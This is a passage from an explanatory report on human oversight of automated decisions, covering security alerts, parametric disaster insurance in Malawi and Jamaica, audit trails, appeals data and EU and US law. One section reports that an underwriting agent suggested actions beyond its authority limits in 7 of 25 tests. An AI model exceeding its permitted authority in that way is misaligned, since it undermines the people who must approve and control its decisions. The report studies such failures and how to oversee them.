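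In the first arrangement, a person reviewed every alert, with waiting times based on working hours. In the second, a language model classified the alerts. The system isolated the target if the model classified an alert as malicious with at least 80% confidence, closed the alert if the model classified it as benign, and sent everything else to a person.

| | Human review of every alert | Automatic response |
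|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain an attack | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

The automatic system took 16 actions a day, and about 2 of them affected harmless activity. In one case it cut off an engineer who was dealing with an incident. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced the total to 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 affected harmless activity.

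The automatic system was about 20 minutes faster but contained little more than half as many attacks, partly because the model could also close alerts and closed some that were real attacks. The two median times cover different sets of attacks, so the 17 that the automatic system contained may have been easier to deal with quickly.

A company could let its software act quickly without letting it dismiss alerts. The software would isolate targets when its confidence was high, and people would review everything else, including the alerts it rated harmless. If each automatic action settled one alert, the analysts would still have about 60 reviews a day. Canale did not test this arrangement, but it would avoid the error that probably hurt the automatic system's results most.

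The delay test gives a rough answer for the isolation itself. About 14 of the 16 daily actions were justified, so *p* is 0.875. If a reviewer stops 90% of the wrongful ones, waiting is worthwhile when isolating a harmless target does more than about eight times the harm that the delay adds to a real attack. Locking one employee out of a laptop for half an hour probably does less harm than that, but cutting off a hospital's medication system could do far more. The same model with the same confidence should therefore isolate the laptop automatically but wait for a reviewer before isolating the medication system.

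### Malawi's drought insurance

In disaster insurance, the automatic action can be the payment itself. A parametric policy pays when an index, such as rainfall or air pressure, passes an agreed threshold, whatever the actual loss. The insured gets money sooner than under an ordinary policy, which pays after someone has assessed the damage. But the insured also takes on basis risk, the risk that the index and the loss don't match, so a country may receive money after a harmless storm or nothing after a disastrous one.

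In 2015 Malawi paid a $4.7 million premium for drought cover from African Risk Capacity, an insurer linked to the African Union. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, a model used satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a typical crop had received enough water, then data on poverty and vulnerability to estimate how many people the drought had affected. If that number passed 1.39 million and the cost of helping them passed $58.58 million, Malawi would receive a share of the excess, up to $30 million.

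A severe drought followed. In May 2016 the government, with UN agencies and charities, estimated that 6.5 million people needed food aid. The model's figure was 20,594, so the policy paid nothing.

The insurer surveyed farmers to find out why. According to its statement, African Risk Capacity (2016), the satellite rainfall data agreed with measurements on the ground, but the model assumed a maize variety that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, while many farmers had switched to one that takes 90. The rain that season came at particularly bad times for the faster variety. With the correct crop, the model gave a reasonable picture of the drought. The insurer issued an amended policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million.

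Malawi received money it would not have been paid under the rule, because people were willing to question the rule. But the president had declared an emergency in April 2016, the insurer agreed to pay in November, and the money arrived in January 2017. It covered about 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response. The payment also depended on the goodwill of the insurer, African Risk Capacity, which belongs to a development organisation run by its member states. A commercial insurer might have held Malawi to the contract.

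ActionAid opposes this kind of insurance for broader reasons, and Reeves recommends spending the money on irrigation and welfare programmes instead. But the insurer's own account supports the main facts.

An earlier drought scheme in Malawi had failed in a different way, because its index averaged rainfall over the whole country. It paid nothing in four years, since wet regions always offset dry ones. If half the country gets 40% of its normal rain and the other half gets 120%, the average is 80%. A policy that pays only below 70% pays nothing, although half the farmers have lost their crops. Michigan's fraud software had a similar flaw, because it spread wages evenly over the weeks.

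Malawi dropped its drought insurance after 2016 but later bought it again. In August 2024 it received $11.2 million for a drought linked to El Niño, according to the Associated Press's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million* (2024).

### Paying before the harvest fails

Even when the index works, these policies pay only at the end of the season, according to Capacity4dev, a European Commission website on development projects. By then, a family may have sold its animals to buy food. With early humanitarian funding, a drought forecast triggers aid before the harvest fails.

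A forecast is wrong more often than a measurement, but acting on one can still be better than waiting under the delay test. Suppose a forecast gives a 60% chance of drought, and aid costs $50 per household. If the drought doesn't come, poor households still benefit from the money, so perhaps only $20 is wasted. If it does come, waiting until the end of the season costs each household another $100 in lost animals and missed meals. Waiting would prevent every false alarm, so *k* is 1. On average, it would save 0.4 × $20, or $8, per household and cost 0.6 × $100, or $60, so the aid agency should pay on the forecast.

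### Jamaica after Beryl and Melissa

In 2024 the World Bank issued a catastrophe bond that gave Jamaica $150 million of hurricane cover. Investors put up the money and earn interest on it. If a bad enough hurricane strikes, Jamaica gets some or all of the money. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond matures.

CVF-V20's *Insights Financial Protection* (2024) explains that the rule divides the area around the island into 19 boxes, each with its own air-pressure threshold. A hurricane's winds are generally stronger when the pressure at its centre is lower. Jamaica receives a payment if the centre passes through a box and its pressure there is at or below the box's threshold, and the payment is larger when the pressure is lower.

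Hurricane Beryl passed just off Jamaica's south coast in July 2024. The government declared the whole island a disaster area, but the bond paid nothing because the air pressure had not fallen far enough, according to Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024). When Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, Jamaica received the full $150 million. An outside firm decided this by comparing the storm's path and pressure, as reported by the US National Hurricane Center, with the agreed thresholds, and the World Bank announced the result (World Bank, 2025). The payout was confirmed nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026).

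The new bond, issued in May 2026, provides up to $200 million and pays at least 30% of that once a storm meets the condition. Suppose, using invented thresholds, that the payment in one box rises evenly from 30% at 935 millibars to 100% at 905. Jamaica would receive $130 million, or 65%, for a storm at 920 millibars. It would receive $60 million for a storm at 935 and nothing for one at 936, although nobody on the ground could tell those two storms apart.

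The economists Sara Jane Ahmed and Jwala Rambarran argued after Beryl that such rigid conditions protect investors and leave Jamaica exposed. George Richardson of the World Bank replied that a bond that pays more often is less attractive to investors. Bretton Woods Project's *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe bond fails to pay* (2024) reports both views. Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection thought Jamaica's other arrangements had given it enough money after Beryl, according to Artemis' *Jamaica’s disaster insurance funds sufficient for Beryl despite no cat bond payout*. Those arrangements include budget reserves, pre-arranged loans and a regional insurance fund. The bond is meant only for the rarest and worst storms.

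Beryl is therefore a weaker case against automatic payouts than Malawi's drought. The Malawi model misrepresented the crop. Jamaica's bond measured the right storm, but the storm did not meet the payout terms both sides had accepted, though those terms left real damage uncovered.

Letting a committee decide after each storm would close some of that gap, but payouts would be slower and the cover would probably be more expensive. The World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica Cat Bond*, on an earlier bond, explains that payment can follow within weeks because nobody has to assess the losses. Fixed terms also let investors calculate the odds of a payout. For the 2026 bond, the chance of some payout is 3.86% a year, or about 15% over four years. The expected payout is 2.48% of the cover a year, about $5 million, and investors earn a risk margin of 6.75%, or $13.5 million. If a committee could order a payment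 whenever the damage looked severe enough, investors could no longer calculate these odds from storm records and would want a higher margin.

The full payout after Melissa does not seem to have deterred investors. The new bond attracted 25 investors, up from 15 in 2024, and demand was high enough for the World Bank to raise the amount above its original target (World Bank, 2026). High returns on such bonds may explain some of this, but investors had also seen that the rule worked as written.

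Human judgement causes much less delay before the season starts. Malawi's insurer needed months of fieldwork in the middle of a food crisis to learn which type of maize farmers were growing. A survey at planting time could have shown this early enough to correct the model without delaying payments.

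## Audit trails, overrides and appeals

An audit trail is a record detailed enough to reconstruct a past decision step by step. Some laws require one, but a company also needs it to find out whether its rules and reviewers work. Malawi's drought insurer found the mistake in its model because it could rerun the model with a different type of maize. A home insurer checking an old cancellation also needs to rerun its model, and whether it can depends on what it saved at the time.

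### A record of one cancellation

The record below is invented. It describes the cancellation of Tom Dahl's policy partway through its term, under a rule that requires a reviewer's approval.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Policy | Tom Dahl, home insurance, March 1, 2026 to February 28, 2027 |
| Inputs | Aerial photograph: vendor's flight of May 9, received June 30, copy saved. Year of roof, 2015: application form of 2019. Two paid claims: claims file, read July 6 |
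| Model | Roof model, version 4.2 |
| Score | July 6: 0.31 chance of a serious defect; 0.08 to 0.52 across ten equally accurate models |
| Rule | Version 3, in force since April 1: propose cancellation if the score is 0.25 or more |
| Approval | July 8: reviewer 17 approved after 72 seconds, having seen the photograph and the score, without contacting the owner |
| Reason for override | None, because the reviewer agreed |
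| Notice | Posted July 10, reason "roof condition", policy to end August 10; post office returned it July 21 |
| Execution | August 10: policy ended, change confirmed in the policy database |
| Outcome | August 19: Dahl called, and staff found that the photograph showed the house next door. August 21: policy restored with no gap in cover |

An auditor can replay this decision by loading version 4.2 of the model, giving it the saved inputs and checking that it returns 0.31. The auditor can then swap in a picture of the right house. If the score drops to 0.06, the wrong photograph caused the cancellation. The replay works only if the insurer kept its own copy of the original photograph, because the vendor may since have replaced it with a newer one. An insurer that saved only the score could confirm little more than that 0.31 is above 0.25.

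The notice was also a problem in Dahl's case. The post office returned it on July 21, but the policy still ended twenty days later. If the record contained only a "notice sent" entry, his case would look the same as one in which the owner read the letter and did nothing. The GEICO customer in West Philadelphia kept driving because she didn't know her policy had ended.

The reviewer had the file open for 72 seconds. One review that short proves little, because some roof damage is obvious, but a median of 72 seconds over several hundred cancellations would be hard to defend. Long review times are weaker evidence of care, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

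### Separate entries for approval and execution

Dahl's record has separate entries for the reviewer's approval and the change to his policy. Huynh, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem*, explain why a system should record the two separately. Their prototype responds to security alerts on educational networks. Fixed rules rate each alert and choose a response, an administrator approves or rejects the medium-risk ones, and a separate component changes the firewall. An approved block may still fail because of a firewall error. If both steps shared one status, "failed" could look like a refusal by the administrator.

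An insurer can have the same problem. Suppose a reviewer approves the end of Dahl's policy and the letter goes out, but the database update fails. Dahl buys a policy elsewhere while his old insurer keeps charging him. If the only entry reads "cancelled", staff will tell him when he calls that he has no policy with them. It is worse if a program ends a policy that the reviewer had decided to keep, because a single "cancelled" entry wouldn't show that nobody approved the cancellation.

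Separate entries also help after a crash. If a computer stops halfway through an action, running it again may apply it twice, and Ruth Pruitt could get two surcharges of 15%. Huynh and colleagues' prototype never repeats an interrupted action automatically. When it restarts, it checks whether the firewall already contains the expected block. If so, it marks the job as complete. If the check is inconclusive, it puts the case on hold for a person.

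The prototype also uses a small language model to write advice for the administrator. In a comparison of 30 runs, other software had to correct the model's output every time. The system logs which fields it replaced, so a reader can tell which parts of an explanation came from the model.

The prototype passed all its tests, but these used simulated alerts on one computer, with only two crash scenarios. The tests confirm that the code does what its designers intended, but Huynh and colleagues did not measure how often it would block a harmless user.

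### Outcomes that nobody sees

Dahl's record has an outcome because he called. If he had moved to another insurer instead, the last row would be blank, and the company would never learn whether his roof would have led to a claim.

Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart conditions, traces the machine-learning version to work by Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017. Medical researchers had described a similar problem, verification bias, by 1983. For example, a hospital may learn whether a screening test was right only for patients who are sent for a definitive test, and those patients differ from the rest.

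Claims on the flagged houses an insurer kept can mislead it about how accurate its risk scores are. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains why, using the example of a judge who knows things that are not in the recorded data. Suppose two houses score 0.31 and an underwriter phones both owners. One has just replaced the roof, so the underwriter keeps that policy and cancels the other. Houses kept this way will have few claims, so the model will seem to exaggerate the risk for all houses that score 0.31. If the record includes what the underwriter learned on the phone, an analyst can at least allow for it.

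A more direct remedy is to inspect a random sample of flagged houses. In the earlier example, the model flagged 6,700 homes, of which 73% had no serious defect. The insurer doesn't know that figure, so it draws 400 of the homes at random and sends an inspector to each. If 292 turn out to be sound, its estimate is 73%, with a margin of error at the usual 95% level of

1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 / 400) ≈ 0.044

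or about 4 points either way. The true share of false flags is therefore probably between 69% and 77%. With 100 inspections the margin would be about 9 points, and with 1,600 about 2. At the $685 that one Bay Area inspector charges, 400 inspections would cost $274,000. Cancelling all 6,700 policies would cost the insurer $14.7 million in wrongful cancellations, so the sample is cheap.

The inspections have to happen before the notices go out, because some owners will repair or replace a roof as soon as they get a letter. The inspector also shouldn't know the score, because an inspector who knows that software flagged a roof may look harder for damage. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) similarly warns that people who check a model's labels on job adverts may be drawn to label well-paid jobs as remote if they can see the pay.

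Inspections reveal defects, not future claims, so the insurer still needs to keep some flagged houses insured, as suggested earlier.

### Checking some cases more than others

An insurer may prefer to inspect the homes with the highest scores. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows that a simple average of the inspected cases is then biased. Suppose 1,700 of 6,700 flagged homes have high scores and 1,020 of those are defective, while the other 5,000 include 780 defective homes. The insurer inspects all 1,700 and a random tenth of the rest (500 homes), and finds 1,020 + 78 defects in 2,200 inspections. The defect rate among inspected homes is about 50%, but the rate among all flagged homes is 27%. The insurer can correct the estimate by counting each home from the random sample ten times, which gives (1,020 + 780) / 6,700, or 27%.

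Inspecting only flagged homes would not find a bad roof that the model had passed. *Who Is the Regression About?* therefore recommends checking unflagged records too, but this takes a large sample when defects are rare. The model missed 200 defective homes among the 93,300 it didn't flag, so 400 random inspections of unflagged homes would find fewer than one defective home on average.

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, turned unequal checking into a continuous procedure. The software gives each decision a confidence score, and an expert reviews every decision below a threshold, plus a small random share of the rest. Whenever a review finds an error, the threshold changes by

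η × (1 − π − α) / π

where π is the chance that the system would have sent that case for review, α is the share of errors the company is willing to leave unreviewed, and η sets the size of the steps.

In this example, α is 20%, the spot-check rate is 5% and η is 0.01. An error among the low-confidence cases, which are all reviewed, lowers the threshold by 0.002, so experts review slightly fewer cases. An error in a spot check raises it by 0.15, so they review many more. The spot-check error moves the threshold 75 times as far because it suggests that many other errors went unseen.

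Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of unreviewed errors stays within (1/η + 1/spot-check rate) / *n* of the target, where *n* is the expected number of errors. Here the margin is 120 / *n*. Over 4,900 wrong flags, the expected share would stay within about 2.5 percentage points of the 20% target, whatever the quality of the confidence scores. The guarantee would be useless with only 120 errors, because the margin would be 100 percentage points.

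The proof assumes that an expert who reviews an error always corrects it, which is hard to believe given the evidence from the child-welfare hotline. The method can guarantee that someone reviews most of the errors, but not that they notice them. If reviewers see 80% of the wrongful cancellations but override only 43% of those, about two-thirds still go through.

### What an override rate can prove

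An override rate of 5% proves little by itself, as the example of the underwriter with 100 proposed non-renewals showed. The random sample makes it more informative. If at least 69% of flags are wrong and reviewers override only 5%, they caught at most 5 of every 69 mistakes, or about 7%, even if every override was justified. Once somebody has measured the error rate independently, a low override rate can therefore prove that review is failing, but not that it is working. If the sample had found 5% of flags wrong, a 5% override rate might mean that reviewers caught every mistake, or that they overrode correct flags instead.

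To tell these apart, the insurer can have its reviewers decide the 400 sampled cases before the inspector's findings arrive. If they override 146 of the 292 flags on sound homes and 11 of the 108 on defective ones, they have overridden 50% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones. By the measure used earlier, the protection they give is 40 points.

### Limiting the damage from a bad rule

A faulty rule can do its damage in one night, while a random sample takes weeks. The insurer in the earlier example has 40,000 home policies, and its program mistakes solar panels for roof damage on 3% of them. The table shows how many wrong notices would go out under different safeguards before the fault was found, if complaints revealed it after ten days.

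| Safeguard | Wrong notices sent |
|---|---|
| None | 1,200 |
| Trial run without effect, with staff checking a sample of the flags | 0 |
| Release to a random 5% of homes first | About 60 |
| Cap of 30 notices a day | Up to 300 |
| Automatic stop at 40 notices a day, twice the usual number | Up to 40 |

In a trial run, the software logs the actions it would have taken without taking them. This prevents the whole loss here, provided somebody checks the flagged roofs and recognises the solar panels. But no letters go out during a trial run, so the insurer can't find out whether they are confusing or go to old addresses. A staged release would expose these problems because real owners respond to it. The insurer should choose the first homes at random, since a pilot in a town with few solar panels would miss the fault.

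A cap slows the damage so that complaints can arrive before most of the notices go out. It suits cancellations but not train brakes, because a railway has to stop every train in danger. An automatic stop reacts faster than a cap, but only to a change in volume. A rule that is wrong from its first day, like the one in Michigan's fraud system, can produce a steady number of wrong accusations without triggering it. The stop should also compare a new rule's volume with the volume human staff produced before it.

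The insurer can also start with a milder step than cancellation. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) proposes a similar approach for networks of connected devices such as cameras and medical monitors. Depending on its confidence and on how critical the device is, the software might send an alert, slow the device's traffic, block it temporarily, quarantine it or call an administrator. The design is untested. A home insurer might first request a photograph, then inspect the house, then raise the deductible for roof damage, and cancel only as a last step. These steps protect nobody if silence alone moves the case to the next one, as it does under rule F in the earlier table.

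Both security designs put time limits on their actions and allow staff to reverse them. A mistaken temporary block therefore ends by itself, even if nobody notices the mistake. A cancellation does not expire, so the insurer needs a way to restore the policy as if it had never ended, including cover for a fire that happened in between. To make this possible, the record must contain the terms of the old policy.

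A waiting period keeps the policy in force for a time after the notice. By the earlier figures, a week's delay costs the insurer about $47 per flagged home, so thirty days cost about $200. The wait is worth its cost if owners use it to stop about one in eleven wrongful cancellations. The waiting period should pause if the notice is returned in the mail, which would have kept Dahl insured.

The software should also check the file again at the end of the wait. Huynh and colleagues' prototype compares each address with a list of protected ones when the alert arrives and again just before it acts, in case somebody has added the address in the meantime. A second check would also catch information that arrives after the decision. Michigan's agency sometimes received such information and did not reconsider the case.

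### Making it possible to disagree

Reviewer 17 had the authority to save Dahl's policy, but that wasn't enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for working out why. It divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. To monitor a system, people need the right information, and they must notice what matters in it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need authority, skill and willingness, and the action must be feasible in the time they have.

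Dahl's reviewer lacked information, because the photograph didn't show property boundaries and nobody had asked the owner. The insurer could give reviewers the boundaries, a street-level picture and the owner's reply. It could also hide the score until the reviewer has written down an opinion of the roof. The reviewer would then be less likely to start from the score, though each review would take longer.

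Three reviewers who each spend seven hours a day on files, at half an hour per file, can review 42 files a day. The insurer can make that number its daily cap, so that a busy week delays cancellations instead of shortening the reviews. The cap protects review time only if managers can't raise it without adding reviewers.

Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a system's output quickly. A company that ranks its underwriters by how many files they close, or by how closely they agree with the model, penalises disagreement even if its written policy encourages it. The company could instead judge underwriters on whether their decisions match the inspector's findings. Asking for a written reason for every decision, not just overrides, would also remove the incentive to agree to save typing.

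Adding reviewers doesn't always help. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would be diffused between them and each might leave problems to the other. An insurer that wants two signatures should give each signer a different task. For example, one could confirm that the photograph shows the right house, and the other could call the owner.

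Planted test cases can show whether these measures work. The company can mix files from the 400 inspected homes, where the correct answer is known, into the ordinary queue and block any letters they would trigger. If reviewers override 30 of 50 planted false flags, they catch 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That estimate is precise enough to detect a team that approves everything, but too rough to rank individual reviewers. The tests should also include correct flags, because otherwise a reviewer could pass by rejecting every file.

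The framework's questions are sensible, but Gaube and colleagues have not tested whether organisations that follow it catch more errors. They tried it on four examples, including air traffic control and insulin delivery, to see whether it helped people describe their oversight and find gaps in it.

### An agent that can recommend but not bind

Software design can guarantee that a person makes the final decision, but it can't guarantee that the person thinks it through. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* describes an underwriting agent that can read files and look up information but can't issue or refuse a policy. It fills in a form with a recommendation, the supporting facts and any unresolved problems. The form has no field for carrying out a decision, and the system records an outcome only after an underwriter authorises it.

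Before the underwriter sees the form, a second agent, the critic, challenges the draft. In one case, a restaurant stated on its application that it served no alcohol, but the attached menu listed cocktails. The first agent missed this and the critic caught it. Across 500 prepared cases, the critic raised the accuracy of the recommendations from 92% to 96%.

In 25 tests of the limits on its authority, the agent working alone suggested actions beyond those limits 7 times. With the critic it suggested none, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 11%. The missing field matters more, because a suggestion in the text can't change a policy by itself.

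Underwriters spent 5 to 10 minutes on each recommendation, compared with about two hours for the whole job by hand. The paper acknowledges that they may come to rely too much on the agent, and recommends regular audits that compare how often they accept its recommendations with how often the recommendations are right. If 4% of recommendations are wrong and underwriters reject only 1%, they are accepting at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

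### When the customer appeals

An appeal lets the customer challenge a mistake that the reviewer missed. The best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage plans, which often require approval before they pay for treatment. These figures include refusals by people as well as by software.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals (about 470,000), and 80.7% of those appeals (about 380,000) succeeded at least partly. About 3.6 million refusals were not appealed.

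Many patients don't know they can appeal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). Others need help appealing. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas refused several times to approve a liver transplant for Amy Smith, a 57-year-old teacher with bile duct cancer. She won approval with the help of a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, and received the transplant in May.

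Successful appeals make up 9% of all refusals and failed appeals 2%, so the appeal success rate of about 80% covers only a small share of refusals. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, depending on the cases nobody appealed.

Two insurers can have identical appeal figures even if one makes far more mistakes. For example, each might refuse 1,000 requests, receive 115 appeals and lose 93 of them. The first could have made 130 mistakes, with most of the affected patients appealing, while the second made 700 and few of the affected patients appealed.

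A successful appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available. The Los Angeles Times reports that at Duly Health and Care, a large Illinois medical practice, about 60% of the refusals overturned on appeal resulted from administrative errors such as missing records. The insurer may have been right to refuse an incomplete request, though the patient still had to wait.

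Finding the error rate requires examining a random sample of all refusals. HHS OIG (2022), the inspector general's office at the US health department, examined a random sample of 250 requests that 15 of the largest insurers refused in the first week of June 2019. It found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules and should probably have been approved. More than 80% of appeals succeeded that year. The causes of wrongful refusals included unnecessary demands for documents and errors by staff and software. If the 13% rate also held in 2024, insurers wrongly refused about 530,000 requests, more than the total number of appeals.

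The success rate of appeals also varies with the type of care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities. According to *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, from the nursing home industry's association, AHCA/NCAL, patients appealed 18% of these refusals and won 95% of the time, after an average wait of six days. For 17% of them, the wait was ten days or more, often in a hospital bed. A companion report found success rates of 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs*.

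KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, which cover the largest insurers. In 2025, these insurers refused 12% of standard Medicare Advantage requests, and 67% of appeals succeeded. The 67% figure doesn't show that appeals became harder to win, because KFF had only percentages for 2025 and weighted them by each plan's enrolment, not by its number of appeals.

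Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded more often than those in Medicaid managed care plans (47%) or in plans from the federal insurance marketplace (43%). One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, so the insurer may review the appeal more carefully before deciding. The plans also cover different patients and treatments, so the comparison can't establish whether automatic review explains the difference.

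A home insurer could copy that arrangement and keep the policy in force until the independent reviewer decides. Dahl would then stay insured while he argued about the photograph, and would not have to find an outside expert himself.

His appeal could also help people who never complain. If the vendor's map was off by one plot, other photographs from the May 9 flight are probably matched to the wrong houses too. The insurer can search its records for every decision that used those photographs, correct the matches and rerun the model.

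## Where the law requires a person

A reviewer approved Tom Dahl's cancellation because his insurer's own rule called for a review, but in many places no law would have required one. European law can regulate the score itself or the decision that follows. Most of the new American laws apply only when an insurer refuses medical care, and the rules on home insurance mainly concern the evidence, such as the age of a photograph.

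### When producing a score counts as deciding

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has barred companies from making decisions by automated means alone if those decisions have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly serious way. A company can still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law allows it. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

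European regulators' guidelines list cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect. If Dahl lived in Lyon and software cancelled his policy without human involvement, Article 22 would apply. It probably wouldn't apply to a 7% change in Ruth Pruitt's car premium. It also doesn't apply to a rule that brakes a train, because braking a train isn't a decision about an individual.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023, in case C-634/21, that Article 22 can apply to companies that sell scores. Such companies used to argue that it did not concern them because their customers made the decisions. In this case, a bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and said the bank had made the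 decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

The case was about credit, but the reasoning also fits an insurer that buys roof scores. If its underwriters override only 5% of the vendor's flags, a court could reasonably find that the insurer draws strongly on them, and the vendor would then need one of the exceptions too. The argument would be weaker for an organisation like the Allegheny County hotline, whose staff departed from a third of the flags. The court set no percentage, but an override rate could become evidence of who really made the decision, even though it proves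 little about the quality of a review.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs off on it. The regulators' guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the closures, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

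### What the company has to explain

In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 on what a person can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that the customer might not pay.

The court held that people are entitled to an understandable account of how a company used their data to reach the result. Handing over a formula isn't enough. A company might instead show how different data would have changed the outcome. It can't refuse just by calling the method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

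Dahl's insurer could give this kind of explanation by telling him that the photograph showed missing shingles and that his score of 0.31 would have been 0.06 with a sound roof. The company can calculate the second score only if it can rerun the model, so the ruling gives European companies a legal reason to keep an audit trail like the one for Dahl's cancellation.

### Plans to loosen Article 22

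The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also criticises the shift from banning such decisions, with limited exceptions, to allowing them under certain conditions.

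Governments opposed part of this. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note to national negotiators, sets out a compromise that keeps the prohibition but clarifies when a decision is "necessary" for a contract. At present, a customer can argue that automation isn't necessary if an underwriter could have made the same decision, which is true of almost any insurance policy. Under the compromise, that argument would fail. An insurer could refuse someone automatically even if underwriters were available, and the customer would have to ask for human review afterwards.

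The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed on its own position. Article 22 was therefore still in force, unchanged, in early December 2026.

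The UK kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company may make most significant decisions by software alone. It has to tell people about such decisions and let them comment, get a person to intervene, and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A British insurer can therefore automate the cancellation of a home policy more easily than the refusal of life insurance based on someone's medical history. The Act treats a decision as automated unless a person had "meaningful" involvement, so having someone click "approve" on every file shouldn't exempt a company from the safeguards.

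### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Motor and home insurance aren't on the list, so the high-risk duties wouldn't apply to the models that score Dahl's roof and Pruitt's driving. Because the list is divided by type of insurance rather than size of harm, it covers a slightly higher life insurance premium but not the loss of a family's home insurance. The list also covers software that ranks emergency calls or decides which police, fire or ambulance crews to send.

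Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically log events while it operates so that people can later trace what it did. Companies that use the system must keep those logs for at least six months, which is short for insurance. Someone who starts paying a higher premium in January may not question it until the policy comes up for renewal a year later. Other laws can require insurers to keep records longer.

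Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. It also requires designers to help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, though. In the COMPAS experiment, a written warning about the program's possible racial bias did not significantly change people's accuracy.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each insurance decision. A human on the loop, who can reverse automatic actions, could satisfy it. To stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, however, a company needs a human in the loop, who has real influence over the decision before it takes effect. A health insurer may need to comply with both laws, and an arrangement that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

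These duties have not started yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of amendments published in July, reports that the EU moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, partly because technical standards had been hard to produce. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities, which would include software bought for a public ambulance service, must comply by August 2, 2030 even if they are not modified.

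The exemption for older systems could discourage insurers from updating them. An insurer with a 2027 pricing model might avoid the duties by never making a big change to it. A model that nobody updates can become much less accurate when conditions change, as happened with lending models in the pandemic.

### Who may refuse medical care

American states have concentrated on health insurance. Several have adopted what is sometimes called a human-only denial rule, which lets software approve treatment but reserves refusals for a person. California passed one in 2024. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes four more:

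| State | In force | What the law requires for a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 11, 2026 | A licensed health professional decides after reviewing the provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's individual circumstances |
| Iowa | July 1, 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides, and AI may not be the sole basis |
| Georgia | January 1, 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in the review, and AI may not supersede that person's judgement |
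| Utah | January 1, 2027 | The person deciding exercises independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

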